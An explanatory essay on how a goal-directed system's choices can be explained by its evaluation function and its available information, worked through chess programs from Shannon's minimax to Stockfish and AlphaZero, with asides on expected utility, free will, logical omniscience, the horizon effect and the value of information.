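# Explaining a goal-directed system's choices by its evaluation function and its information

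## How a chess program chooses a move

The actions of a goal-directed system, such as a person, a route planner or a chess program, depend on how well their expected results serve a goal. People usually explain what such a system did by citing the information it had and how it ranked the results it could bring about. For example, a driver took the side road because she had heard of a jam on the main road and wanted to be home by six. Computer scientists and philosophers have often used chess programs to study such explanations. In a simple chess program, the programmer has written down everything that affects the choice, so anyone can check the explanation against the code.

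A chess program's options are the legal moves in the current position, around thirty for most of a game. The consequences of an option are the position it produces, the replies the opponent then has, and the positions those replies produce. The goal is checkmate, but it is usually too many moves ahead for any computer to trace every path to it. The program therefore also has an evaluation function, a rule that gives each position a score, and it ranks its options by those scores. Before moving, it works out the consequences of its options and of the replies to them, which programmers call search. The program's available information is what it has observed, stored or computed by the time it moves. This includes the position on the board, the rules, and the part of the tree of moves and replies that the search has covered. It does not include consequences of the rules that the program has not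 computed.

Chess programmers traditionally count scores in pawns, so that +1.0 is as good for the program as being one pawn ahead. (The developers of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, have since tied their scale to results, and there +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning.)

### Two moves and four replies

Suppose a program that scores positions in pawns is comparing two moves. Move A takes a pawn with a knight and leads to a position scored +1.0. Move B puts a rook on a better square and leads to a position scored +0.2. A program that looked no further than these positions would play A.

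This program searches two moves deep, its own move and the opponent's reply. The opponent has two replies to A. One doesn't capture the knight, and the resulting position scores +1.2. The other captures the knight with the pawn's defender, so the program has traded a knight, worth about three pawns, for one pawn. That position scores −2.0. The two replies to B make little difference.

| Move | Score at once | After one reply | After the other reply | Value two moves deep |
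|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The last column comes from a procedure with the name minimax. For each of its own moves, the program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, and it takes the score after that reply as the value of the move. Then it plays the move with the highest value. A is worth −2.0 and B is worth +0.1, so the program plays B. If $s_{a,r}$ is the position after move $a$ and reply $r$, and $V$ is the evaluation function, the chosen move is

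$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{r}\ V(s_{a,r})$$

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the Bell Laboratories mathematician Claude Shannon drew the same calculation as a small tree with three moves and three replies to each. The replies that are worst for the machine leave it with scores of +1, −7 and −6 respectively, so it chooses the first move. A deeper search alternates between taking the maximum score on the machine's turns and the minimum on the opponent's.

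### The general rule

Chess spares its players two difficulties: there are no dice, and both sides see the whole board. A system with only partial knowledge cannot list the exact result of each option. It can still weigh the possible results by how likely they are, and the general rule for doing so is to choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, I)\, V(o)$$

Here $a$ is an option, $o$ is a possible outcome, $I$ is the available information, $P(o \mid a, I)$ is the probability of $o$ given $I$ if the system takes $a$, and $V(o)$ is the score of $o$. Each option's total is the sum of its outcomes' scores, each multiplied by its probability. The formula selects the option with the largest total.

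Decision theorists know the total as expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, walking free and dry is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella comes to 5 and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the rule favours taking it. The entry presents the rule as advice about how one ought to choose, and notes that people often don't choose that way. Used as an explanation, the same formula becomes a factual claim about how some particular system works. The probabilities then have to be the system's own, since a system cannot act on odds that it has no access to. (Theorists also dispute what "if the system takes that option" means in odd cases where choosing an option is evidence about something the option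 does not cause. In ordinary chess the rival readings agree.)

The general rule reduces to minimax when the program treats the worst reply as certain, because only one term of each sum remains, −2.0 for A and +0.1 for B. If the program instead assigns probability $p$ to the opponent missing the stronger reply, whichever move the program plays, A is worth $1.2p - 2.0(1-p)$ and B is worth $0.3p + 0.1(1-p)$. A is then better when $p$ exceeds 0.7, so capturing the pawn is the better move against a careless enough opponent, even though the evaluation function is unchanged.

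One can also read minimax without probabilities, as a preference for the option with the best guaranteed result. A program that expects a perfect opponent and one that plays safe will make the same move here, so the move alone does not show which description is right.

Minimax also differs from the probability-weighted rule in using only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. If the −2.0 in the table is changed to −0.5, a program using minimax still plays B, because −0.5 is still below +0.1. Under the probability-weighted rule, the same change makes A the better choice above $p = 0.4$ instead of above 0.7. The distances also matter in the umbrella case. If the three outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

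### "It played B because ..."

In the full explanation of the program's move below, italics mark the words about information and bold marks the words about evaluation.

> The program played B because *the opponent can answer A by taking the knight, which leads to a position* **that scores −2.0**, while *both of the opponent's replies to B lead to positions* **that score +0.1 or more**. *The search assumes that the opponent finds the strongest reply*, and **the program ranks options with higher scores first**.

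The score of −2.0 depends on information, because the search had to reach that position, and on evaluation, because the scoring rule counts a knight as three pawns. The phrase "the strongest reply" also combines the two, since the rules of chess determine which replies are possible and the scores determine which of them is strongest.

A programmer can change the search or the scoring rule without changing the other. If the programmer cuts the search to one move and keeps the scoring rule, the program compares +1.0 with +0.2 and plays A, blundering into the loss of a knight. Suppose instead that the programmer keeps the search but adds 2.5 points to the score for an exposed enemy king, and that the opponent exposes its king by taking the knight. The position that scored −2.0 now scores +0.5, so A is worth +0.5 against +0.1 for B. The program sees exactly the same positions as before but plays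 A, giving up the knight for an attack. An observer with only the record of the game would see the same move in both cases.

### Determinism

Every step of this example was deterministic. The program listed moves, applied a fixed formula, twice kept the smaller of two numbers, and then kept the larger of the two results. It will play B every time it starts from the same position with the same settings.

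Philosophers use the word "determinism" for a much broader idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it, roughly, as the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Indeterminism is the view that the same past and the same laws leave more than one future possible. Physics has not settled which is true, partly because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations. A program can be deterministic in either case, because it needs only hardware reliable enough that the same input and the same stored data give the same output.

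The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. Incompatibilists deny this. They commonly argue that free will requires being able to do otherwise, and that nobody can do otherwise if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

A chess program's move can be determined without being predictable or fated, though people easily confuse these ideas. Shannon observed that the designer of a chess machine could in principle calculate its move in any position, but that in practice this would take far too long, and that with equal time for both, the machine might well play the stronger game. A fated move would happen no matter what anyone did, whereas the program plays B only because of how the comparison came out. With +0.5 in place of −2.0, the same deterministic procedure would play A.

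### Purpose in machines

The modern study of purpose in machines grew out of a failed weapons project. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts that this work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea into a general account with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), called behaviour purposeful when one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. By this definition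 a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, but a clock is not, because there is no final condition toward which it moves. The torpedo works by negative feedback, using signals from the target to measure its remaining error and correct its course. The paper used "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way, and stated that teleology so defined is not opposed to determinism. The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions were too loose, since they implied that a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move.

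Shannon's chess machine uses a choice process, a computation that compares the consequences of several options and outputs the one ranked best. A torpedo has a purpose too, but it only corrects a single course. Shannon first presented the design in March 1949. It was an outline on paper, with routines to list the legal moves, a routine to score a position by a rough count of material and a few other features, and a master routine to do the maximising and minimising. He picked chess because its rules sharply define both the permitted moves and the goal, and because people generally believe that playing it well takes thought. He wrote that a working program would force people either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to narrow their concept of thinking.

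### Questions the case raises

Did the program really choose B? In a reply published in the Computational Complexity blog post *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), the AI researcher David McAllester thought such programs do have options to choose from. On his view, "the computer could move a pawn" means only that moving the pawn is a legal option for it, which is true even if the computation is deterministic. A reader objected that a thrown rock would then have options as well, since it too might have gone another way. Unlike a rock, though, a chess program works out where its options lead and compares the consequences, and the computer scientist John McCarthy credited chess programs with a simple form of free will for this reason in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). The harder part of the reader's objection is that this program could only have produced B in this position,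 so it is fair to ask what "could have played A" still means.

In the running example, one can check the explanation by opening the program and finding the −2.0. With an animal or a large neural network, an observer may have only the behaviour, and a story about scores and information might fit that behaviour without describing anything inside. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the words "may be interpreted" in their definition were vague. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) argues that a system has free will, in a practically useful sense, if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent with alternatives to choose from and control over what it does. He does not require its algorithms to be indeterministic.

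Shannon suggested that his machine pick at random among moves of nearly equal value, so that an opponent who had beaten it once could not win again by repeating the same game. Another reader of the blog post asked whether a program that breaks ties at random would have free will, since it would have both choice and unpredictability. The values here, −2.0 and +0.1, are too far apart for Shannon's random choice to apply. But if a coin toss had decided between A and B, would the move have been more the program's own choice, or less?

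## The evaluation function and how it differs from the goal

The program in the running example rejected A because of a score of −2.0, but the rules of chess define only wins, draws and losses. A program that contains the rules can already identify checkmate, so it is not obvious why it needs a second way of rating positions.

### Why knowing the goal is not enough

Some games need no second rating. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon pointed out that a simple rule determines which player can win from any position. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move is in a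 losing position. A machine with this rule plays perfectly by looking one move ahead.

Chess positions also fall into three fixed classes: White can force a win, both sides can force at least a draw, or Black can force a win. An exact evaluation function would score these classes +1, 0 and −1. A program with such a function could play perfect chess by searching one move ahead, but nobody has a practical way to compute it for chess as a whole. Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ possible lines of play from the starting position. A machine that examined one line per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

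A chess program that had only the goal of checkmate would search a few moves ahead in the opening, find no checkmates, and rate every move equally. An approximate evaluation function breaks the tie by scoring the positions where the search stops, using features that correlate with winning.

Approximate scores can also reflect how difficult a win will be, which exact scores do not. A player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a player who is a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one, yet an exact function would score both positions +1. Shannon thought an approximate function should score them differently. The difference matters only to players who can make mistakes. Shannon imagined two players who never made any sitting down, looking over the pieces, and at once either one resigning or both agreeing to a draw.

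### Shannon's weighted sum

Shannon's own example of an approximate function adds up differences between the two sides:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Here $\Delta$ means White's number minus Black's, so $\Delta Q$ is +1 if White has one more queen than Black. $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ count queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, weighted by their traditional chess values. $D$, $S$ and $I$ count doubled pawns (two on the same file, or column), backward pawns (ones that have fallen behind their neighbours) and isolated pawns (ones with no friendly pawn on the next file). Each of these weaknesses subtracts half a pawn from that side's score. $M$ is mobility, the number of legal moves available, and each extra move adds a tenth of a pawn.

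The goal enters the formula only through $K$, the king. Both sides always have a king in legal play, so the term is an artificial stand-in for checkmate. Shannon gave it a weight of 200 because that exceeds the largest possible total of the other terms, and any other number that large would have worked equally well.

Suppose White has a bishop where Black has a rook, which scores 3 − 5 = −2. White also has one more pawn (+1), Black has two more isolated pawns (+1), and White has twelve more legal moves (+1.2). The formula's total is +1.2 in White's favour, even though White is one point behind on pieces and pawns.

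Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and said that many more terms belonged in the sum. He said the chess principles behind the formula had only "a kind of statistical validity" and that probably every one had counterexamples. He also warned that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions. A player who has just captured a queen is nine points up only until the opponent recaptures. In the running example, move A's first score of +1.0 has this fault because it counts the captured pawn before the opponent has a chance to take the knight.

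### From hand-built features to trained networks

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, still used essentially a sum of this kind. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns and that its builders could set 8,150 parameters. One set of tables dealt only with rooks. A rook's value depended on which pawns stood on its file, how well the enemy had blocked the file, and how near the file was to the centre. If its own side's pawn on the file could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this detail was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

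Deep Blue also scaled its king-safety score by the amount of material on the board, so the score had full weight with most pieces present and almost none in the endgame. This made it more likely to trade pieces whenever its own king was less safe than its opponent's. The tendency was a side effect of the scaling, though a spectator could have mistaken it for a liking for exchanges.

The team set most of the weights by hand and got some of them wrong. Using an automated tool, they found that their values for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and they raised them before the 1997 match.

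Stockfish relied on a weighted sum of hand-built features until August 2020, when its developers added a small neural network, a formula with many adjustable parameters. In cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), the mathematician Adam Goucher describes that first version. Its inputs are facts about which piece stands on which square, each combined with the position of a king. The first layer has 10.5 million parameters, the other three have about 17,500 in total, and the output is a single score. An ordinary move changes only two or three of the inputs for each king, so the engine can update the first layer instead of recomputing it. This is why the network is called an efficiently updatable neural network, which programmers abbreviate backwards as NNUE.

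The developers set those millions of numbers by training the network, not by hand. They took the scores Stockfish gave millions of positions after searching ahead, and adjusted the network until its scores without search came close to them. The network halved the engine's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, but it evaluated positions much better. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test in which the network version won 24,193 games against the hand-built version and lost 8,543.

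DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its evaluation from the results of games it played against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It began with random play and knew nothing about chess except the rules. Each game ended with a result $z$ of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Its network takes a position and outputs probabilities for the possible moves and a value $v$, which estimates the average result from that position. If positions of some kind lead to wins 60% of the time, draws 30% and losses 10%, the right value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

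*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go programmers had little choice but to use learning, because nobody had written successful rules of thumb for evaluating positions.

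The two approaches have since merged. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-built evaluation completely. In January 2026, Stockfish 18 added network inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Stockfish's developers trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions. All of these positions were scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that set out to reproduce AlphaZero's results. The leading engine of 2026 therefore combines the fast search of the older tradition with an evaluation learned from the scores of an AlphaZero-style network.

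### Goal, evaluation, utility and reward

AlphaZero's goal is to win, and anyone can check at the end of a game whether it has. Its evaluation $v$ is an estimate of the result made before the game ends, so it can be wrong. For example, a $v$ of +0.9 is wrong in a position where the opponent has a forced win, even if it fits most positions of that type.

Deep Blue had databases of known results for every ending with five or fewer pieces. When its search reached one of these positions, it gave the position a score with two parts. The known result came first, and the ordinary evaluation only broke ties. Given a choice between a lost position and several drawn ones, it would pick the drawn position with the highest evaluation.

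Utility, in decision theory, is a number that represents how an agent ranks outcomes, including gambles between them, not how likely those outcomes are. Suppose a chess player can choose a quiet move that wins 5% of the time, draws 90% and loses 5%, or a wild move that wins 40% and loses 60%. If the player assigns a utility of 1 to a win, ½ to a draw and 0 to a loss, the quiet move has an expected utility of 0.5 and the wild move 0.4. In the last round of a tournament, a player who needs a win may value a draw no more than a loss. For that player, the quiet move has an expected utility of 0.05 and the wild move 0.4. The two players can agree about every probability and still choose differently because their utilities differ.

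AlphaZero's designers settled this question by scoring a draw at 0, halfway between a loss and a win. Its value $v$ therefore combines a forecast of the result with their decision about how much a draw is worth. If they had scored a draw at −1, the same as a loss, the same forecasts would have led AlphaZero to choose the wild move.

Reward and loss belong to training. The reward is the signal that training uses as its measure of success, which for AlphaZero is the result $z$. The loss is the quantity that the training procedure reduces by adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$:

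$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the forecast $v$ was from the result. The second is smaller when the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ are closer to the probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ that the search produced. The third discourages very large parameters.

A low loss is quite different from a won game. If the network forecasts −0.9 and AlphaZero then loses, the first term is $(-1 + 0.9)^2 = 0.01$. If it forecasts 0 and AlphaZero wins, the term is 1. On this measure a well-predicted defeat is a hundred times better than a surprising victory, but AlphaZero doesn't steer towards predictable defeats, because the search picks moves using $v$ and $\mathbf{p}$ and never computes the loss. Some training targets are further still from the goal. The network documented in *sable chess net*, which belongs to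 a much smaller engine, learns to match a blend of 90% search score and 10% game result. (For trained agents outside games, it is often less clear how the reward relates to what the agent ends up pursuing.)

### "It wants material"

People who watch chess programs often say that a program wants material, meaning pieces and pawns, which predicts many of its moves but not its sacrifices. It predicts many moves because extra material usually helps to win and most hand-built evaluations give it a lot of weight. But in several games against Stockfish, AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term strategic advantage. Those moves, which would look like blunders if material were the goal, make sense if material is one of several signs of a good position and an engine will give it up when the rest of the position is worth more.

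The description "collector of pieces" fits some chess programs better than others, but even a program that ranks most of its moves by material is better described as a poor chess player. Suppose someone strips Shannon's formula down to the piece counts and the king term. This program would take a pawn while its opponent prepared an attack beyond the range of its search, and it would lose many games that way. But because the formula still includes the king term, the program would give up its queen and everything else to get a forced checkmate once one came within range.

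The same goes for the two programs in the running example, the original and the one whose bonus for an exposed enemy king changes the −2.0 to +0.5 and the choice to A. Both have the same goal, and both scores estimate how well the program stands, so the programs differ in their estimates, even if one looks cautious and the other aggressive. A programmer could test which estimate is better by playing the position out many times. If the attack usually failed, the +0.5 would be a mistake by the second program's own goal, and the programmer should cut the bonus. No such test could show that the tournament player was wrong to value a draw at nothing.

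### What the numbers mean

The first program prefers B to A, with scores of +0.1 and −2.0. Plain minimax uses only the order of the scores, so the 2.1-pawn gap has no effect on the program's choice. Scores that matter only for their order are called ordinal.

The same is true of the bonus for the exposed king. Any bonus above 2.1 makes the second program play A, so a bonus of 30 leads to the same move as one of 2.5. With the larger bonus, the value of A rises only to +1.2, not +28, because the opponent's better reply is then to leave the knight alone.

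When outcomes are uncertain, the distances between scores matter as well. Suppose one option is certain to lead to an outcome worth 4, and another leads to 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble averages 5, so the probability-weighted rule selects it. Replacing every score with its square root preserves the order, but the gamble then averages about 1.58 and the sure outcome is worth 2, so the rule selects the sure outcome. Scores whose spacing matters in this way are cardinal. The changes that never alter the rule's choice are multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. For example, if every score is doubled and then raised by 3, the gamble averages 13 and the sure outcome is worth 11, so the rule still selects the gamble.

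A chess program's choices can depend on the spacing between its scores, even though chess has no dice. AlphaZero's search favours moves with a high average value over many simulated continuations, and changing the spacing changes those averages. Deep Blue used minimax, but it also gave bonuses to opening moves that grandmasters had often played. A move with a 10-point bonus could be chosen if it was no more than 10 points worse than the best alternative. The program also spent extra time searching if the score of its best move had fallen by 15 points or more since the previous round of search. Shannon's suggestion of picking at random among nearly equal moves depends on spacing too.

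So a statement about how much a system prefers something needs to refer to a part of the system that uses the size of the gap. For a system that weighs gambles, the gap can be expressed exactly as a probability. The sure 4 is worth as much as a 40% chance of 10 (and otherwise nothing) if the system uses the original scores, or a 63% chance if it uses the square roots. Decision theorists disagree about whether such figures measure how strongly an agent wants things or only summarise how it chooses under risk. A system that uses the square roots might gain less and less from each extra point, or it might dislike gambling, and it would make the same choices among these options either way.

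Two systems' evaluations can't be compared just by reading off their scores. A program that counts in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, has scores a hundred times larger than one that counts in pawns, but it plays the same moves. The scale can also change between versions of the same engine. The change log in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) records that a position with a 50% chance of winning scored 113 centipawns in Stockfish in June 2020 and 167 in July 2022. The scores rose as the developers changed the evaluation, not because Stockfish valued winning more. The developers therefore tied the scale to the chance of winning.

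## The information the system can use

With the same scoring rule, the program in the running example plays A if it searches one move deep and B if it searches two. The board and the rules of chess are the same in both cases. Together they imply that the opponent can answer A by taking the knight, but the program finds this reply only when it searches two moves deep.

A system can use what it has observed, stored or computed only if its choice process can access that information in time. A file of opening moves on disk doesn't count if a game-playing program never opens it. False information counts too, because a system can act on it. If a driver took a side road because she had heard of a traffic jam, that explains her choice even if the jam had already cleared.

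### What the rules already settle

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of a chess position could be defined objectively, without mentioning a "perfect player". In his analysis, White can force a win within a given number of moves exactly when there is a set of possible continuations that all end in a White win by then and that includes an answer to every move Black could make. If no such set exists for any number of moves, White may still be able to avoid defeat indefinitely, which makes the game a draw. If White can't do that either, Black can force a win.

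People now call this Zermelo's theorem, and textbooks often add that he proved it by working backwards from the end of the game. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated his paper and found no such argument in it. Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win could take.

The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár later described the won positions in a way that is easy to turn into a procedure. The procedure starts with the set of all positions in which White has given checkmate. It adds each position where White is to move and at least one move leads into the set, and each position where Black is to move and every move leads into it. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. The set then holds all of White's won positions, a second run finds Black's, and the rest are draws. The best move leads to the best class available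 and, in a won position, brings the win closer.

The board and the rules determine the best move, but outside endings with very few pieces, no engine can work it out because there are too many lines of play to follow. Zermelo remarked that an exact answer for the starting position, which nobody has found, would make chess "lose the character of a game".

### Logical omniscience

Standard theories of knowledge ignore the difference between what an agent's data imply and what the agent has worked out. In these theories an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. As Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, this has the consequence that

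$$(K\varphi \wedge K(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi)) \Rightarrow K\psi$$

where $K\varphi$ means that the agent knows $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is true in all of those worlds and $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ in all of them, then $\psi$ is true in all of them too. The agent therefore knows everything that follows from what it knows. By this standard, a beginner who has just learned the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win from the first move. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem, which logicians call logical omniscience, to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

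Expected utility theory has the same flaw, because the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. Suppose the information $I$ in the general rule includes the rules of chess and the current position. The probability that White can force a win, given $I$, must then be 0 or 1, even if no one has calculated which.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. An agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its universe and still be unsure of most of what follows from them. Similarly, a chess program knows the rules and the current position but is unsure of most of their consequences. The general rule can explain what such a program does only if $I$ stands for what the program has computed, and if we accept probabilities that an ideal reasoner would not have.

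Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of modelling agents that are not omniscient. Algorithmic knowledge suits chess programs best. In this model, the agent has an algorithm that takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows the statement if the algorithm returns "Yes". For the statement "the opponent can capture the knight after A", the program that searches one move deep would return "?", and the program that searches two moves deep would return "Yes". Both would return "?" for "White can force a win from the starting position".

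Information theory has a similar puzzle. In the theory Shannon published in 1948, a deterministic computation can't add information to its input. By that standard, AlphaZero's network learned almost nothing, since it came from the rules of the game and a simple learning procedure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this can't be right, and trace the puzzle to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. They propose a measure, called epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation can create information. The −2.0 in the running example is a small case of this, because the board and the scoring rule had fixed the number all along, but it could not affect the move until the search produced it.

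### The horizon effect

Stopping a search early can do more harm than leaving a danger unnoticed. Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) gave the name "horizon effect" to errors that arise when a program scores the kind of unsettled position Shannon had warned about.

The usual remedy is quiescence search. When the regular search reaches its limit, the program keeps following captures until the position is quiet before applying the scoring rule. With it, the program that searches one move deep would follow the capture of its knight after A, score A at −2.0, and play B.

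A search that follows only captures still misses other threats. In Berliner's best-known example, which Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, gives in modern notation, a black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by pushing a pawn to c4. White will lose the bishop whatever happens. A program that searches three moves deep and then follows captures compares these lines:

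- **Retreat at once.** White plays the bishop to b3, Black pushes the pawn to c4, and White makes some other move. The capture search then finds that the pawn takes the bishop.
- **Give up a pawn first.** White pushes a pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. Black takes the pawn, and White retreats the bishop to b3. The three moves are now used up. Black's push to c4 is not a capture, so the program never examines it and scores the bishop as safe.

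The program gives up the pawn because losing a pawn is better than losing a bishop. The threat is still there on its next turn, so the program trades a rook for a bishop to delay the threat past the end of its search again. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The program correctly ranks bishops above pawns, but its knowledge algorithm is unsound in Halpern and Pucella's sense. It can return "Yes" for a false statement, here "the bishop is safe after the pawn push".

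Searching deeper helps less than one might expect. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives a position, based on a study by the computer scientist Hermann Kaindl, in which a white bishop attacks Black's queen along the longest diagonal. The queen can't leave the diagonal because Black's king is behind it. Black can block the bishop with four pawns, one after another, but the bishop can take each of them. Even a search eight moves deep may end with four pawns lost and the queen apparently saved. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* page quotes the programmer Robert Hyatt's view that searching critical lines more deeply can reduce the problem but can't eliminate it.

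A program can also take a small gain because a larger one lies beyond the depth of its search. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion, and two quiet bishop moves would guarantee that it becomes a queen. A program searching three moves deep pushes the pawn immediately. Black has to give up a knight for it, and White must then checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is hard.

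Good engines now handle the old examples correctly. Friedel wanted his readers to see for themselves how a 1983 program threw away a won game trying to save a doomed rook, but a modern engine still won when he cut its thinking time to a thousandth of a second per move.

### Positions that a search can skip

A program doesn't need to score every position within its search depth. Suppose the program in the running example examines B first and finds it is worth +0.1. It then examines A, and the first reply it tries, capturing the knight, scores −2.0. A can be worth no more than −2.0, because the opponent will choose either that reply or one even worse for the program. The program can therefore reject A without examining the other reply.

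This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. The name refers to the two bounds that the program carries through the tree, the best results that each side can already be sure of. It leads to the same move as a full minimax search of the same depth, and Stockfish uses a refined version of it. If every position has $W$ legal moves and the search is $D$ moves deep, a full search scores $W^D$ final positions. Marsland gives the smallest number that alpha-beta can manage with:

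$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets round $D/2$ up and down to whole numbers. Marsland puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 35. At that average, a full search to a depth of ten would score about 2.8 quadrillion final positions, while alpha-beta could score as few as 105 million or so. Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, so it would need about two months for the full search and a fifth of a second for alpha-beta's minimum. Alpha-beta reaches that minimum only if the program tries the best move first in every position, so programmers put a lot of work into guessing which moves to try first.

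In the pruned search, the program never scored the position worth +1.2. It would still have played B if that position had been worth +50 or −50, so the position's score doesn't help explain the move. Two facts are enough to explain it: every reply to B leaves the program with at least +0.1, and some reply to A leaves it with less than that. A program that examined A first would have to score all four positions, but the same two facts would explain its move.

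Some programs also use forward pruning, which drops moves that look unpromising. Marsland warns that this is error-prone. If the program dropped the knight capture this way, it would value A at +1.2 and play it. In that case the missing score does belong in the explanation, because the program would have played B if it had computed that score.

### Hidden facts

In chess, whatever a program lacks it could in principle compute. A poker player can't work out the opponent's cards by thinking longer. Game theorists group the situations that a player can't tell apart into an information set, and a strategy has to specify the same behaviour throughout each set. A player who holds two kings and faces a bet must respond in the same way whether the opponent has two aces or nothing. (The response may include a random element, but the probabilities must also be the same.)

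Suppose the pot contains 30 chips, including the opponent's bet, and it costs the player 10 to call (match the bet and compare hands). Based on how the opponent has played, the player estimates a 0.8 chance that the opponent has a stronger hand and a 0.2 chance that the opponent is bluffing. Suppose also that the game has an unusual rule that lets the player pay 2 chips to look at the opponent's cards.

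| Option | Opponent is stronger (0.8) | Opponent is bluffing (0.2) | Expected chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | −10 | +30 | −2 |
| Fold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay to look, then call only a bluff | −2 | +28 | +4 |

Without looking, the best the player can do is fold. Looking raises the expected result from 0 to 4 chips, and it would be worth doing at any price below 6. If $x$ is the hidden fact, the most that a player should pay to learn it is

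$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a E[V \mid a, x] \;-\; \max_a E[V \mid a]$$

Here $E[V \mid a]$ is the expected score of option $a$. The first term is the average score if the player learns $x$ before choosing, and the second is the best expected score without learning it. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative for an agent who maximises expected utility, as long as learning $x$ is free and changes nothing else. The second condition can fail in a game, because an opponent who expects the player to learn $x$ may stop bluffing.

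Information has a positive value only if some possible finding would change the choice. If the opponent never bluffed, the player would fold whether or not they looked, so looking would be worth nothing. The score that alpha-beta skipped was worthless to the chess program for the same reason.

### Changing one part at a time

An experimenter can test an explanation of this form by changing the system's information while keeping its evaluation function fixed, then doing the reverse. If the explanation is right, the system's choice should change in exactly the cases the formula predicts.

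The table shows the predicted moves in the running example. The second scoring rule adds 2.5 points for an exposed enemy king.

| Search | Original scoring | With the king bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One move deep | A | A |
| Two moves deep | B | A |

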